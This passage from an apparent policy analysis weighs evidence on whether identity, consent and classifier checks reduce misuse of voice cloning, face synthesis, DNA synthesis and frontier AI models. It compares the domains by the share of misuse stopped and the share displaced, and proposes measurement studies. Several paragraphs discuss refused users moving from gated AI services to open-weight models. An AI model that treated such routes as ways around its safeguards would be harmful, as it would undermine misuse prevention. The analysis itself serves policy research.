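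That is only weak evidence that the rules have no effect on crime, because the crime data are poor and four years may be too short to show an effect. Stricter rules could also deter some crimes while exposing others, leaving the recorded total unchanged. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Fracassi and colleagues cite estimates that authorities intercept only 0.1 to 1.1 percent of illicit funds, while compliance costs $200 billion to $400 billion a year. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder.

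Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), a summary of Nazzari and Reuter's review, says that banks' reports of suspicious transactions do help investigators and frequently support cases against drug traffickers and other criminals. It also notes that banks earn money from the customers they are supposed to report, a conflict of interest that AI companies and DNA suppliers share. Nearly every large American and western European bank has paid a fine for anti-money-laundering failures.

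Money laundering usually follows another crime, so a bank that catches a launderer cannot undo that crime. A DNA supplier or AI company can refuse a customer before the harm occurs, so its checks have a better chance of preventing it. But the banking evidence should lower expectations of what identity checks achieve when many institutions apply them reluctantly.

### The four domains compared

The table gives the best available evidence on each input. Most of the entries are judgements, because published data exist for only a few.

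| Domain | g: misuse using gated services | s: share stopped | d: share going elsewhere | h: relative harm of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | Unknown; investigators seldom identify the tool | Close to zero for a ticked box; unmeasured for consent verification | Probably high for organised fraud and lower for casual abuse | Probably near 1, since free models are good enough for a phone call |
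| Synthetic faces | Probably low for sexual video; higher when a popular app offers the feature | 98.4% for one filter in OpenAI's own test; unmeasured for consent checks | Probably high among forum users; unknown for casual ones | Near 1 for the person shown, if the image is convincing |
| Made-to-order DNA | Unknown, since known attempts are so rare | At most 5% in the 2023 MIT test | Unknown | 1 if another supplier ships the same gene; much lower if none will |
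| Frontier AI models | Unknown; some attackers use several models | Apparently higher for classifiers than for identity checks | High in Anthropic's cases, which are not typical | Lowest just after a large advance, then rising as rivals catch up |

For voices, the missing value of g matters most, because consent verification cannot affect groups that already clone voices on their own computers. If organised fraudsters mostly use cheap commercial services, verification could reduce losses until they switch to other tools, and permanently where they never switch.

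Face synthesis seems to have two groups of users with different habits. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a few open-weight models are becoming the dominant tools for sexual video. A gate on hosted services will not affect people who already use these models, so the paper focuses on the developers who train them without filtering out sexual material and the websites that distribute them. But Grok's millions of sexualised images came from a public account on a popular social network, years after downloadable image models became available. Many of the people who requested them had presumably never installed such a model. When a service like Grok stops filling these requests, many of its users will probably not look for another.

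In 2023, DNA suppliers refused too few orders for screening to prevent much misuse. Thirty-six of 38 suppliers shipped the MIT researchers' orders, so screening could have prevented at most about 5 percent of similar purchases, even if no refused buyer had gone elsewhere. The new federal policy should raise that figure for the suppliers it covers. As more suppliers refuse the same order, fewer refused buyers should succeed elsewhere, because they would have to find a laboratory sample, or a machine and the skill to use it. Each supplier that joins therefore makes screening more useful, and the last few to join could prevent more misuse than the first few.

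Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months in cyber skills, so an attacker refused by a closed model today can often get similar help from an open-weight one within the year.

### How strong each side's case is

Gates can be defended even if some people go elsewhere. Most of the crime studies found little displacement, and the booters that returned lost most of their customers. Many people misuse a tool because it is readily available, and a modest obstacle deters them. A gate can still force more determined users to use a weaker tool, as Anthropic's classifiers did with the influenza researcher. Temporary effects can also be worthwhile. The 1995 disruption of the methamphetamine supply lasted less than two years but kept many people out of hospital. For a harm as severe as a pandemic, even the 8 percent in the first row of the illustrative table would justify a considerable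 burden.

A sceptic would reply that the users who do the most damage are also the best at finding substitutes, so studies of burglars and teenagers overstate how well a gate works against them. In the best measurement of an online gate, users gave up only about a fifth of the time they had spent on the sites that restricted access, or a tenth of their total time. Checks by banks have cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year without measurably affecting the underlying crimes. Gates also harm honest users, for example when they are wrongly refused or their documents are stolen. A gate can make things worse if it drives people to tools that nobody monitors. Anthropic learned about the platform and the researcher only because they used Claude, and it could not have warned anyone about work done on a private computer.

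Present evidence favours sceptics of identity checks used alone. Every study that measured the checks' effect on the underlying activity found it small or undetectable, and they most clearly help investigators. The case for gates is stronger for classifiers on a model with no close rival, and for any check that makes casual abuse less convenient on a popular service. Both conclusions could change, because nobody has measured the effect of a consent or identity check on actual harm in any of the four domains.

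### Studies that could settle it

A useful study would follow misuse across providers and measure harm to victims, since a single company's records cannot show whether a user gave up or went to another provider. Researchers should also register in advance which outcomes they will measure, as Lang and colleagues did, because companies and campaigners both have an interest in the answer.

Banks could help to estimate g for cloned voices, because they routinely record the calls they receive and fraudsters sometimes use cloned voices to impersonate customers. Voice companies could test a sample of those recordings for their own watermarks and other signs of their models. The share that no company recognised would give an upper limit on the use of tools without a gate, although the sample would not represent scam calls to grandparents.

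For DNA, authorised testers could repeat the MIT exercise, but take the same harmless test order to another supplier after each refusal and record how many refuse in a row. This would measure s and d together without waiting for an attack. The November policy already requires NIST to run adversarial tests on suppliers, so the extra cost would be small. The testers should keep the names of suppliers that fail confidential until those suppliers have fixed the fault.

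AI companies could measure the effect of identity checks by introducing them gradually. A company might choose at random which accounts with mild signs of resale must verify first, then compare later misuse in that group with misuse in the remaining accounts. Several companies could also exchange coded identifiers to find out how many refused users appeared elsewhere. Random assignment would be irresponsible for accounts suspected of serious misuse, so the results would apply mainly to lesser misuse.

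The European Union's ban on nudification apps has already begun a natural experiment. Researchers could compare member states with similar countries outside the Union, before and after 2 December 2026, as the age-check studies compared American states. Visits to the banned apps will almost certainly fall, but that alone would be weak evidence that abuse had fallen. Better measures would be reports from victims, requests on forums and downloads of models that do the same thing. If visits fall while these stay level, the ban will have moved the abuse without reducing it.
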